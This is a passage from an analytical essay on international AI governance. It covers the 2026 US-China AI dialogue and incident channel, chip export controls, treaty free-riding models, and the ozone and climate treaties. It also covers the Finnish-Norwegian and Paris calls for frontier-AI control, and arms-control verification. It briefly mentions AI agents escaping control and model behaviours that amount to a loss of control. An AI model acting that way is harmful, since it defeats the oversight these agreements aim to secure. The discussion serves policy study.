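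Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman call this kind of cooperation collusion in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). Two firms that dominate a market can compete with each other and still work together to keep a third one out. The superpowers had a similar interest in keeping other states from getting nuclear weapons, since every new nuclear state would have reduced the influence of both. Working together helped because each could put more pressure on its own allies than its rival could.

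By common estimates, the United States had about four times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1967. But the Soviet Union already had enough to do terrible damage in any war, so a larger American stockpile added little to American safety. The treaty also put no cap on either arsenal. The two governments first limited their own long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in the number of launchers.

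### What carries over to AI

Both countries appear to want to keep dangerous capabilities from third parties. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wanted future talks to cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said that the two presidents had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). A deal on these topics would not require either country to hold back its own best models, so it would resemble the 1968 treaty more than the Baruch Plan.

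Keeping others out is harder with AI, though. Few countries can produce advanced chips, just as few can produce enriched uranium. But a trained model is a file, and running a copy takes far less compute than training it. Several Chinese developers let anyone download their models, which wins them users abroad. To collude with the United States, China would have to tell its companies to stop releasing their most capable models this way. The leading American developers would give up much less, since they mostly keep theirs private.

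The nuclear treaty also left the contest between the superpowers roughly unchanged, because neither expected to win it by adding a few more warheads. American leaders talk about AI differently. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes President Trump as telling reporters, "Whoever wins SI wins." (SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's preferred name for AI.) If he is right, even a modest lead could be decisive, and each side would have to consider how any shared rule would affect its chances of winning.

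The obstacle to agreement in 1946 applies more easily to AI. A leader will want evidence that the other side is complying before it gives anything up, and a follower will not want to open its laboratories to a rival that is still ahead. But the gap in AI is only one of degree. In 1946 only one state had the weapon, whereas the United States and China both have capable models and something to reveal.

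### The September summit

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed AI seventh among the results. The two countries agreed to set up a China-US AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, to hold the next exchange in November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents.

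The American version is almost the same. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which calls the new body the Super Intelligence Dialogue, sets the next exchange "by November 2026" and refers to "SI incidents". The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese list of results uses "AI" throughout. The mismatch may be harmless, but many researchers use "superintelligence" much more narrowly than "AI", and neither text defines either term.

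The two countries' chief trade negotiators, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, lead the AI dialogue, according to China's Ministry of Commerce. They had already held a first session during trade talks between 20 and 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Both governments' use of "next" for the November meeting fits the ministry's account, though some reports called that meeting the inaugural one. The arrangement makes AI part of a negotiation that both presidents care about, but it could also let tariff disputes disrupt the AI talks.

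The incident channel had few details. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题*, a report from Singapore, summarised an unusually frank post by a social media account of China's state broadcaster. Drawing on Chinese negotiators, the post listed what the two sides still had to settle, including what counts as a major risk, which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control, which incidents a government must report, and how quickly. It also argued that a spoken promise wasn't enough and that a side that failed to report should face some consequence.

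Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government first needs a domestic system that makes its large AI companies report serious incidents, because neither can warn the other about an incident it hasn't heard of. The two sides would then have to agree on a threshold for sharing these reports, he said, and probably assign technical staff. In mid-November, public statements still did not show who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

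The United States and the Soviet Union took years to fill similar gaps. They set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but didn't agree until 1971 on which incidents required a warning. That agreement covered any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. A channel without such a definition can still be useful in an emergency, but a government that wants to stay silent can decide that an incident wasn't serious enough to report.

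### November in Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent gave more detail about the dialogue, describing plans to share methods for testing models and to create a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods would go slightly further than exchanging views, because a good test for a dangerous ability can reveal something about how a country's own models perform.

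The Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN) gave 27 November as the date of the next session. It is unclear whether the session took place, and neither government appears to have announced a result by early December. This silence is only weak evidence that the dialogue has stalled, because a quiet meeting or a short delay would explain it as well as a cancellation would.

The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific Rim leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese accounts are more general. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always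 remains under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) added that they would draw up an action plan, though for the relationship as a whole.

Bessent's wording leaves the agreement's scope unclear. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quoted him referring to "any military decisions" at one point and to launching a "major military operation" at another. The first would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover little more than starting a war, which no government is known to be planning to leave to software. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

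In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi set a precedent by affirming that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published that commitment in writing. The 2026 understanding is potentially broader, but it rests mainly on one official's television interview. Its depth is low for now, because it is hard to find anything either military would have to do differently.

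Trump went a little further at a press conference on 20 November, when he said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI because the technology might be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. The press conference came just after the Shenzhen summit, where, VOA reported, he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two positions are compatible if he wants bilateral arrangements but not multilateral ones.

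### Chips as an instrument of power

The United States has acted more like a hegemon in restricting chips than in writing shared rules. Since October 2022 it has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China. It can restrict even chips made abroad, because their makers depend on American designs, software or machinery. By November 2026 the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could get with a licence was the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia.

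Chinese companies could still rent better chips in data centres abroad. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this as well. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a licence requirement for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The requirement took effect on the day the presidents met. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, Global Times reported, but the meeting went ahead.

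These controls could make an agreement more likely by giving Washington something to trade, and chips can also be a reward for other countries that join. But neither government appears to have offered to trade chips for safety commitments. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, though he conceded that China would then make its own. Bessent said that Chinese buyers were already ordering few H200s while their country built up its own chip industry. Washington will have less to offer as that industry succeeds.

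The controls also affect how Beijing interprets American statements about AI safety. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing interviewed by Global Times, thinks the United States wants the two countries to manage risks jointly while it keeps its technological advantage. That seems a fair description of American policy, and an official in Washington might agree with it. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that any limit the United States proposes is meant to preserve that advantage as well as to manage risks.

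### China's proposals

China's preferred institutions would spread authority more widely. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China suggested basing in Shanghai. Beijing also wants the United Nations to have a central role. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, repeated this in September 2026 while welcoming the dialogue with Washington, according to Yeni Şafak. The post from China's state broadcaster argued for making the AI talks part of a wider framework that gives more countries a voice.

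Power-based theory can explain China's proposals. Krasner argued in *Structural Conflict* (1985) that poorer states favour universal bodies with equal votes because these let them influence outcomes they couldn't change through wealth or force. China is powerful, but it trails the United States in AI and can expect many developing countries to support it at the UN. It would also benefit from hosting a body in Shanghai. The proposals may still be sincere, since a state can believe in wider participation and also benefit from it. But China has promoted institutions in which it would have more say without offering comparably specific limits on its own developers.

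### Whether a lead makes restraint easier

Trump defended not sharing American AI technology by saying after the September summit, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind. Together, these remarks amount to the claim that a country leading in AI refuses limits because it is ahead.

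The opposite claim is that a secure lead makes restraint less risky. A developer that is 12 months ahead can spend four months on extra safety tests and still be eight months ahead. A developer with a three-month lead would fall behind if it did the same. Similarly, the political scientist John Ikenberry argues in *After Victory* (2001) that the winners of major wars have sometimes accepted limits on their own power to get weaker states to agree to a lasting order that suited the winners.

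Which claim is right depends partly on the kind of limit. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and both countries advance at the same speed.

| Shared rule | Effect on the gap | Who has more reason to object |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop where they are | China stays 12 months' work behind for as long as the rule lasts | China |
| Both halve their speed | China now needs 24 months to reach the present American level | China |
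| Both stop at the level the United States will reach in six months | The gap closes when China arrives, 18 months from now | United States |
| Both report serious incidents | None | Neither, apart from the loss of secrecy |

Some limits would protect a leader's advantage, so a leader has reason not to refuse them all. The more likely problem is that each side rejects the rules the other prefers, as happened in 1946. China's position on nuclear weapons fits this pattern. The leaders of China, Russia and the United States agreed in Shenzhen to talk about reducing nuclear risks, but Global Times presented three-way negotiations as unfair while China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two. China is behind in both nuclear weapons and AI. It resists talks that might freeze the nuclear gap but welcomes talks on AI, which so far have not threatened to freeze anything.

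Estimates of the American lead over China in AI vary with the speaker and with what is being compared. Trump said the lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people say two. Bessent said that China is probably many years behind in chips. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, agrees that the United States is ahead but thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Bessent and McGuire could both be right, because a new chip factory takes years to build and perfect, while a developer can learn from a rival's published models within months.

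If Trump's figures are correct, the United States could pause for four months and still lead by at least eight. Yet he ruled out slowing down, which counts against the idea that a comfortable lead is enough to produce restraint. Someone who holds that idea could reply that the lead isn't secure, citing McGuire's view and the government's hurry to close the rental loophole. But they could give the same reply after any refusal, whatever the size of the lead.

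Bessent gave another reason why waiting may do harm even when the lead is large. He argued that American developers must stay ahead because their models are the best defence against dangerous Chinese ones, which he said attackers were already using. On this view the lead protects the United States every day, so giving up even a month of it weakens that protection, whereas someone who thinks only finishing first matters could give up any months not needed to win.

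The size of the lead also explains timing poorly. Lianhe Zaobao reported that Trump said on 29 September that he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI, because cooperation would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. Less than eight weeks later he announced the joint guardrails. The American lead had not obviously shrunk in between, so something else probably changed his mind, perhaps the technology outages and voters' hostility to data centres that KJZZ mentioned.

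The American lead explains the content of the 2026 arrangements better. An exchange of views, a warning channel and human control over major military action would all leave the gap between the two countries about where it is. Capping training compute at the same level for both would narrow it. If the United States agreed to such a cap, that would be strong evidence that its fear of the technology had begun to outweigh its wish to stay ahead.

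## Why other countries join, stay out or free-ride

If the United States and China agreed to limit frontier AI, about 190 other countries would still have to decide whether to accept the same limits. Most of them would be safer whether or not they joined, so each could benefit from the agreement without accepting its limits. The economist Scott Barrett studied this kind of free-riding in environmental treaties, which no outside authority can enforce. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he found that such treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource. He explained why with a simple model in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1997).

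### How many countries join

In the simplest version, a country that restrains itself loses c, and every country, itself included, gains b. Because b is less than c, no country restrains itself alone. But treaty members choose together, and if all k of them restrain themselves, each gains kb and loses c. They will do so if kb is at least c, so the stable number of members is the smallest whole number that is at least c/b.

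Suppose that in a group of ten countries, each country that restrains itself bears a cost (c) of 5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit (b) of 2. Then c/b is 2.5 and three countries join. Each member gets 3 × 2 − 5 = 1, while each of the seven outsiders gets 3 × 2 = 6 because it bears no cost. If all ten restrained themselves, each would get 10 × 2 − 5 = 15.

No member wants to leave this group of three. If one did, the other two would each give up 5 through restraint and gain only 4, so they would stop, and the country that left would get 0 instead of 1. No outsider wants to join either, because as the fourth member it would get 3 instead of 6. The ten countries therefore end up with a total of 45 when they could have had 150.

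More countries join when cooperation brings smaller gains. If b falls to 0.6, nine of the ten countries join, but even full participation would be worth only 1 to each. If b rises to 4, only two join, although full participation would be worth 35 to each. When restraint is very valuable, a couple of countries benefit from restraining themselves even if no others do, and the rest can rely on them. In one of Barrett's examples, all 150 countries cooperate, each giving up 149 to gain 150.

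Threats of retaliation can keep two rivals honest, but they don't solve the problem for a large group. Suppose ten countries agree to restrain themselves and one cheats. The other nine could stop their own restraint until the cheat makes amends by spending a round restraining itself alone. Each of the nine would get 2 in that round. If they instead forgave the cheat at once and resumed full cooperation, each would get 15, so they would rather forgive, and the cheat knows this. In a group of three, punishing brings each country 2 and forgiving only 1, so the threat is believable. In a group of four, forgiving brings 3 and the threat fails, so three is again the largest group that can sustain full cooperation.

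Barrett also tried assuming that states always keep the treaties they sign. In this simple case the number of members didn't change, because countries that dislike the burden can stay out without breaking a promise. Better verification of an AI agreement would therefore help members trust each other, but it wouldn't give outsiders a reason to join if they get the benefits for free.

### Penalties and tipping points

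Now suppose that every member restricts trade with outsiders, and that each member's restrictions reduce each outsider's payoff by 1. Each outsider still gains 2 from each member's restraint, for a net gain of 1 per member.

| Members already in | Staying out, no penalty | Staying out, with penalty | Joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| 9 | 18 | 9 | 15 |

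With three members, an outsider does equally well by joining or staying out, so the agreement could stay stuck at three. With more than three, an outsider does better by joining, and the gain grows with each new member until all ten countries have joined. Full membership is then stable, because a country that left would get 9 instead of 15.

A minimum-participation clause can get an agreement past that point. If the treaty takes effect only when five countries have ratified it, no country has to restrain itself until at least four others have ratified too. Barrett observed that most treaties end up with more parties than their clauses require. He took this as a sign that the clauses mostly help countries coordinate and do less to deter free-riding.

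The table assumes that penalties cost members nothing, which is rarely true of trade restrictions. If each outsider costs each member 0.5 in lost trade, a country gains by joining only once more than five countries are in. A group of three would not impose the penalties, because restricting trade with seven outsiders would cost each member 3.5 and the treaty is worth only 1 to it. A coalition that wants to use trade penalties therefore has to be fairly large from the start or control something that outsiders badly need.

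### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, used nearly all of these devices. It could take effect only after at least 11 ratifications from parties that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals. Members then had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members, and later had to stop exporting the chemicals to non-members and importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators, from non-members. Non-members that could show they followed the rules were exempt from these restrictions.

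Poorer countries objected to the Montreal Protocol's limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, arguing that rich countries had caused most of the damage and that substitutes would be expensive. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply, but China and India still held out for money. In 1990 the members set up a fund with $160 million for its first three years and promised up to $80 million more if those two joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

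Money alone might not have been enough. In the example without penalties, a fourth country loses 3 by joining the group of three, while each existing member gains 2. The three could cover its loss by paying it 1 each, which would leave them with 2 each instead of 1. But any one of them could then leave and get 6 instead of 2 while the other three carried on. A fund can bring new members in, but something else, such as trade restrictions, has to keep the countries that pay for it from leaving.

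Barrett argued that industrial countries gained so much from a ban on ozone-depleting chemicals, compared with its cost, that each would have wanted one even if no other country acted. On his account, they had little temptation to free-ride. The trade limits stopped production from moving abroad, and the fund made the ban attractive to poorer countries. Ozone science and a change of position by the chemical company DuPont also helped. If he is right, the Montreal Protocol is good evidence that penalties and payments can complete an agreement that the main producers already want, but weaker evidence that they can force unwilling producers to accept one.

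### Kyoto and Paris

Some delegates to the ozone treaty wanted it to be the model for the climate agreement that governments negotiated in Kyoto in 1997. Barrett noted soon afterwards that the Kyoto Protocol shared several of the ozone treaty's features but had no penalty for staying out. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Members that missed their targets had to make larger cuts in the next period, but they could avoid this by not accepting targets for that period. Canada, which was far above its target, announced its withdrawal in 2011.

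Kyoto's minimum-participation clause also gave Russia a great deal of bargaining power. The treaty needed ratifications from industrial countries that had produced 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, and without the United States it could reach that figure only if Russia joined. Russia ratified in late 2004, a few months after the EU had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. A similar clause in an AI treaty that required both the American and the Chinese signature would protect each country from being restrained alone but let either hold up the whole treaty.

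The 2015 Paris Agreement attracted almost every country by letting each government choose its own target. The United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026. No other country has left. This may show that the agreement is resilient, as its supporters believe, but countries also gain little by leaving when they set their own obligations.

The economist William Nordhaus proposed in *Climate Clubs* (2015) that countries with serious climate policies should put a uniform tariff on imports from countries without them. In his simulations, a modest tariff could hold together a large coalition, while only very small ones were stable without it. The closest existing measure is the EU's carbon charge on imports such as steel and cement, which has applied to goods imported since January 2026. The charge is not part of the Paris Agreement, which has no trade measures.

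### Where AI differs

Ozone and climate treaties can work even if a few countries stay out, because each country's restraint does some good by itself. But if one uncontrolled AI system could do catastrophic harm everywhere, restraint by nine of the ten countries able to build it might achieve nothing.

Economists call this a weakest-link problem. A country has no reason to free-ride unless it expects to gain something by going ahead, because abandoning restraint also ruins its own protection. But each country has to trust all the others. If each rival is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the rest, a country with one rival can be 90% confident of general restraint. With four rivals its confidence falls to 66%, and with nine to 39%. In the trust dilemma with a 40% danger, a state needed 67% confidence for restraint to be the better choice, so four rivals would already be slightly too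 many. Few countries have developers near the frontier, which makes general restraint easier to achieve.

Some of the danger may instead add up project by project. If each reckless project has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, five of them together have a 41% chance, and stopping three reduces it to 19%. A partial agreement would then be well worth having. But much of the gain would disappear if engineers, investors and customers moved to the two remaining projects and sped them up. Nobody knows which description fits better, and the answer probably differs between dangers.

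Most countries have no frontier developer to restrain, but they have some influence over the countries that do. They decide whether to host data centres for companies that want to escape stricter rules elsewhere, whether to sell the machines and materials that chip makers need, and which models to allow in their markets.

### Access to chips

The most developed proposal for an AI penalty is the Secure Chips Agreement described in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that had not met international safety standards. A new agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would set the standards and check compliance. The agreement copies a rule in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment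 to countries without international safeguards.

In the worked example, the penalty grew with every member. A penalty based on chips would need only a handful of suppliers, and Belfield names the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each sensitive good that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Buyers can't protect themselves for long by stockpiling, because newer chips soon make the old ones uncompetitive. The affected chips are under 1% of all high-end chips, so ordinary trade could continue.

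Belfield expects countries that supply chips to want the rule on withholding them out of self-interest. A government that has imposed costly safety requirements on its own developers will not want to equip a "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven, that undercuts them. The ozone treaty's trade limits appealed to its members for the same reason. This self-interest makes the threat to withhold chips more believable.

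The agreement would develop in four stages. Members would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owners in a registry, which could begin with reports from just six companies. They would then hold each owner responsible for passing chips on and audit a random sample. Later they would require security features in the chips, such as a way to confirm location. They would withhold chips from countries outside the system only in the last stage.

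Belfield acknowledges that a ban encourages smuggling, methods that need less compute, and rival chip industries. Countries that import many chips, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, might also resent a system that allows only some countries to have the technology. Belfield thinks the safety agency would probably begin without China, but argues that existing export controls shut China out completely, while the new agreement would at least offer it a way back in.

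Access to American chips has become a weaker incentive for China to join since 2024, because Chinese buyers can now get some of those chips and have ordered few. The agreement might work no better against China than today's export controls. It looks more useful for stopping a third country from becoming a haven, provided that Chinese suppliers can't yet replace American chips there. It also depends on the United States agreeing to sell chips under a shared rule, when it can now decide for itself who gets them.

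### Markets and shared benefits

A jurisdiction with many consumers can also set conditions for selling to them. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts its models on the European market, wherever it trained them, and a company may find it cheaper to meet the strictest rules everywhere than to build two versions. The EU can do this without American or Chinese consent, but it risks retaliation. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

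The ozone treaty shows the limits of refusing market access. Customs officers could find the banned chemicals in a refrigerator. Members also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as some electronics, and decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible. Similarly, a regulator can test an AI model that is on sale, but it is much harder to learn how a foreign developer trained the model, or what stronger systems it uses only internally. Refusing market access also does little about models that anyone can download. A column in The Indian Express, *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, points out that such Chinese models already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, beyond the reach of rules for Western developers.

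The other option is to reward countries for joining. The same column advises India to join any open framework but to accept oversight only if it gets fair access to compute and models. China and India bargained in a similar way over the ozone fund. But that fund paid countries to give up chemicals they used, and most developing countries have no frontier AI to give up. Payments would have to buy something else, such as a promise to inspect data centres on their territory.

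Sharing AI also carries a risk that sharing refrigerants did not, because an agreement may be meant to stop the most capable models from spreading. Belfield's agency would promote research and access as well as check safeguards, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. Help with testing, places in joint research and computing time for medicine or farming would be safer rewards than copies of the strongest models. These rewards seem unlikely to persuade a government to join if it wants its own AI industry.

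### The leaders' call of September 2026

Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) at the United Nations in New York on 21 September 2026. Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that he was responding to concerns from people inside AI companies, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

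The call makes three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety procedures, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise and trusted testing.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross thresholds of capability.

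Støre compared this institution to the IAEA. The leaders did not ask for a slowdown (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). Their call is not binding and does not define the thresholds (Hindustan Times, 2026). It is also unclear who would make testing mandatory, since that demand is addressed to companies.

The first 22 signatories, who included both Finland's president and its prime minister, came from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) that a 21st country had joined by the next day. WAM reported in *Guterres welcomes global call to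 control frontier AI models* (2026) that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the initiative and repeated its request for an institution.

The United States, China, Britain, France and India were all absent. Of Belfield's five suppliers, which could enforce a chip agreement, only the Netherlands was among the first signatories. Taiwan may have been absent because it is not a UN member. The Emirates signed, although Belfield had expected them to resent conditions on chips. That is mildly encouraging, but supporting the general idea of verification is much easier than accepting inspectors.

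By Barrett's reasoning, 20 signatures are not very surprising. Most of the restraint would fall on American and Chinese companies, so these governments were mainly asking others to restrain themselves. Their call was still bolder than the recent summit declarations, none of which proposed a verification body.

### What followed

The United States responded two days later at a Security Council meeting on AI, where Michael Kratsios again rejected centralised international control, according to The Indian Express.

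France took up some of the same ideas in November. A meeting of about 50 participants convened by President Macron, some attending by video, produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Scott Bessent took part, ABC Color reported in *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

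The lists of signatories differ. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain. The Canadian prime minister's office left out Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. The nine are France and the eight countries whose leaders attended, so the Dutch list may count attendees as signatories. Each list includes only five of the 20 countries from September. The meeting was small and the text remains open to new signatories, so the absence of the other 15 doesn't show that they changed their minds.

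The Paris text is more detailed than the September call. Its signatories promised a common framework for testing frontier models, a public collection of non-sensitive test results, and confidential channels for employees to report dangers. Several developers also signed, and promised to be able to shut down their models even during training and internal use. But the signatories agreed only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for incidents would help, and did not repeat the demand for an international institution.

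*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text was too weak. *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) notes that the French announcement contained no timetable or penalties. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Allowing different approaches makes it easier for countries to join but harder for them to agree on a single standard.

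Smaller groups have continued the work. Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway agreed to explore sharing methods for testing AI. Their agreement, published by the Cabinet Office as *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), creates no legal obligations. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Britain also plans to promote the subject when it chairs the G20 that year. The G20 may matter more because the United States and China both belong to it.

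### Whether middle powers can start alone

The Indian Express column argues that middle powers should build a system that the two leading states, the United States and China, can join later. Its evidence comes from UN talks on cyber security, which began in 2004 and produced 11 voluntary norms of state behaviour in 2015. The columnist concludes that the main rivals must take part if norms are to win general agreement, and that a ten-year process is too slow for AI. These lessons conflict, since waiting for the rivals is one of the things that slows such talks. Starting without them is a reasonable compromise if the early members choose rules that the rivals could accept later without admitting defeat.

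AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, thinks a global agreement is the wrong place to start. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said negotiations would take years while companies carried on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against computer attacks, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. For the EU, at least, enforcement is compatible with a global agreement, because enforcing its own law against foreign developers would give them a reason to prefer a common international standard, much as a trade penalty gives outsiders a reason to join a treaty.

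The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines gives some idea of what such a coalition can achieve. Canada and Norway helped lead the negotiations in 1997, and more than 160 countries joined even though the United States, China and Russia stayed out. Members destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in them nearly ended. But after Russia invaded Ukraine, five members bordering Russia decided that they could no longer accept a ban that did not bind it. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland had left by January 2026, and Poland left in February.

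Distance protects many members of the landmine treaty from countries outside it, but would offer little protection from a foreign AI system. Middle powers with their own AI developers would therefore have good reason to refuse strict limits while the United States and China stayed out. They have much less reason to refuse shared tests, common formats for incident reports or a register of chips, which would be useful to them even if neither country joined.

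## Monitoring, secret advances and the time left to respond

A government that limits its own AI developers will want to know whether its rivals are doing the same. States seldom agree to limit their weapons, and many of the agreements they do reach include no inspections, even though enough inspection would make cheating almost impossible. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspection is often the obstacle to agreement, because inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying.

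### Why states refuse inspectors

An arms race costs both sides money that they could have saved by agreeing on the same balance in advance. Fear of secret cheating is the usual explanation for why states fail to agree, but Coe and Vaynman find it incomplete, since a state can always prove its compliance by letting the other side look wherever it likes. However, these inspections also reveal other information. A visit to confirm that a military base holds no banned missiles, for example, may show how to attack the base.

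Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to make cheating unprofitable, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the agreement. A simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's model shows where the lower limit comes from. Suppose a secret weapons effort costs a state 1 a year, has a 10% chance of success each year, and is worth 50 if it succeeds. The state also gets 10 from the agreement, but loses this if the effort succeeds or the other side detects it. Cheating gains the state 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4 on average, before subtracting the expected loss of the agreement. That loss reaches 4 only if the other side has at least a one-in-three chance of detecting the effort that year. If the effort has a 20% chance of success, the other side needs an 88% chance of detecting it.

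The upper limit on the inspection a state can safely accept depends on what else the inspectors would see. If this state could accept at most a 60% chance of detection, it could make the first agreement but not the second. Inspection therefore needs to be much closer when a technology allows a fast breakout, meaning a secret advance past an agreed limit to gain a lead before others can respond.

Spies and satellites are sometimes enough to verify compliance, and states can then agree without admitting inspectors. Otherwise, they need inspections that reveal little beyond whether a state is complying. Where no such inspections exist, Coe and Vaynman expect no agreement.

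### Iraq, warships and missiles

They test this on three arms races that together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war, so American spying alone was not enough. Iraq suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing weapons work and protecting him. He had reason to worry, because the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams while the United States was supporting plots against him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

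Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count the hulls. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, because conscripts and civilian aircraft factories could switch quickly to military use. Britain resisted inspections. Its stocks of war material were so low that the head of the navy feared inspectors would expose the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

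The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited long-range missiles in 1972, when satellites could monitor the launch silos. Intermediate-range missiles were harder to count because they sat on mobile launchers that could move at night. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then concluded that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most secret factories. The 1987 treaty that eliminated these missiles used a narrower method. A sensor at a missile factory showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. By then, Soviet leaders also suspected that their military was using secrecy to hide incompetence more than strength.

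The cases fit the theory, although nobody can test Coe and Vaynman's claim that Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections that didn't threaten Saddam. The 1987 treaty is the most useful case for AI because the negotiators reduced the security risk by inventing a narrower method of inspection.

### Where AI falls

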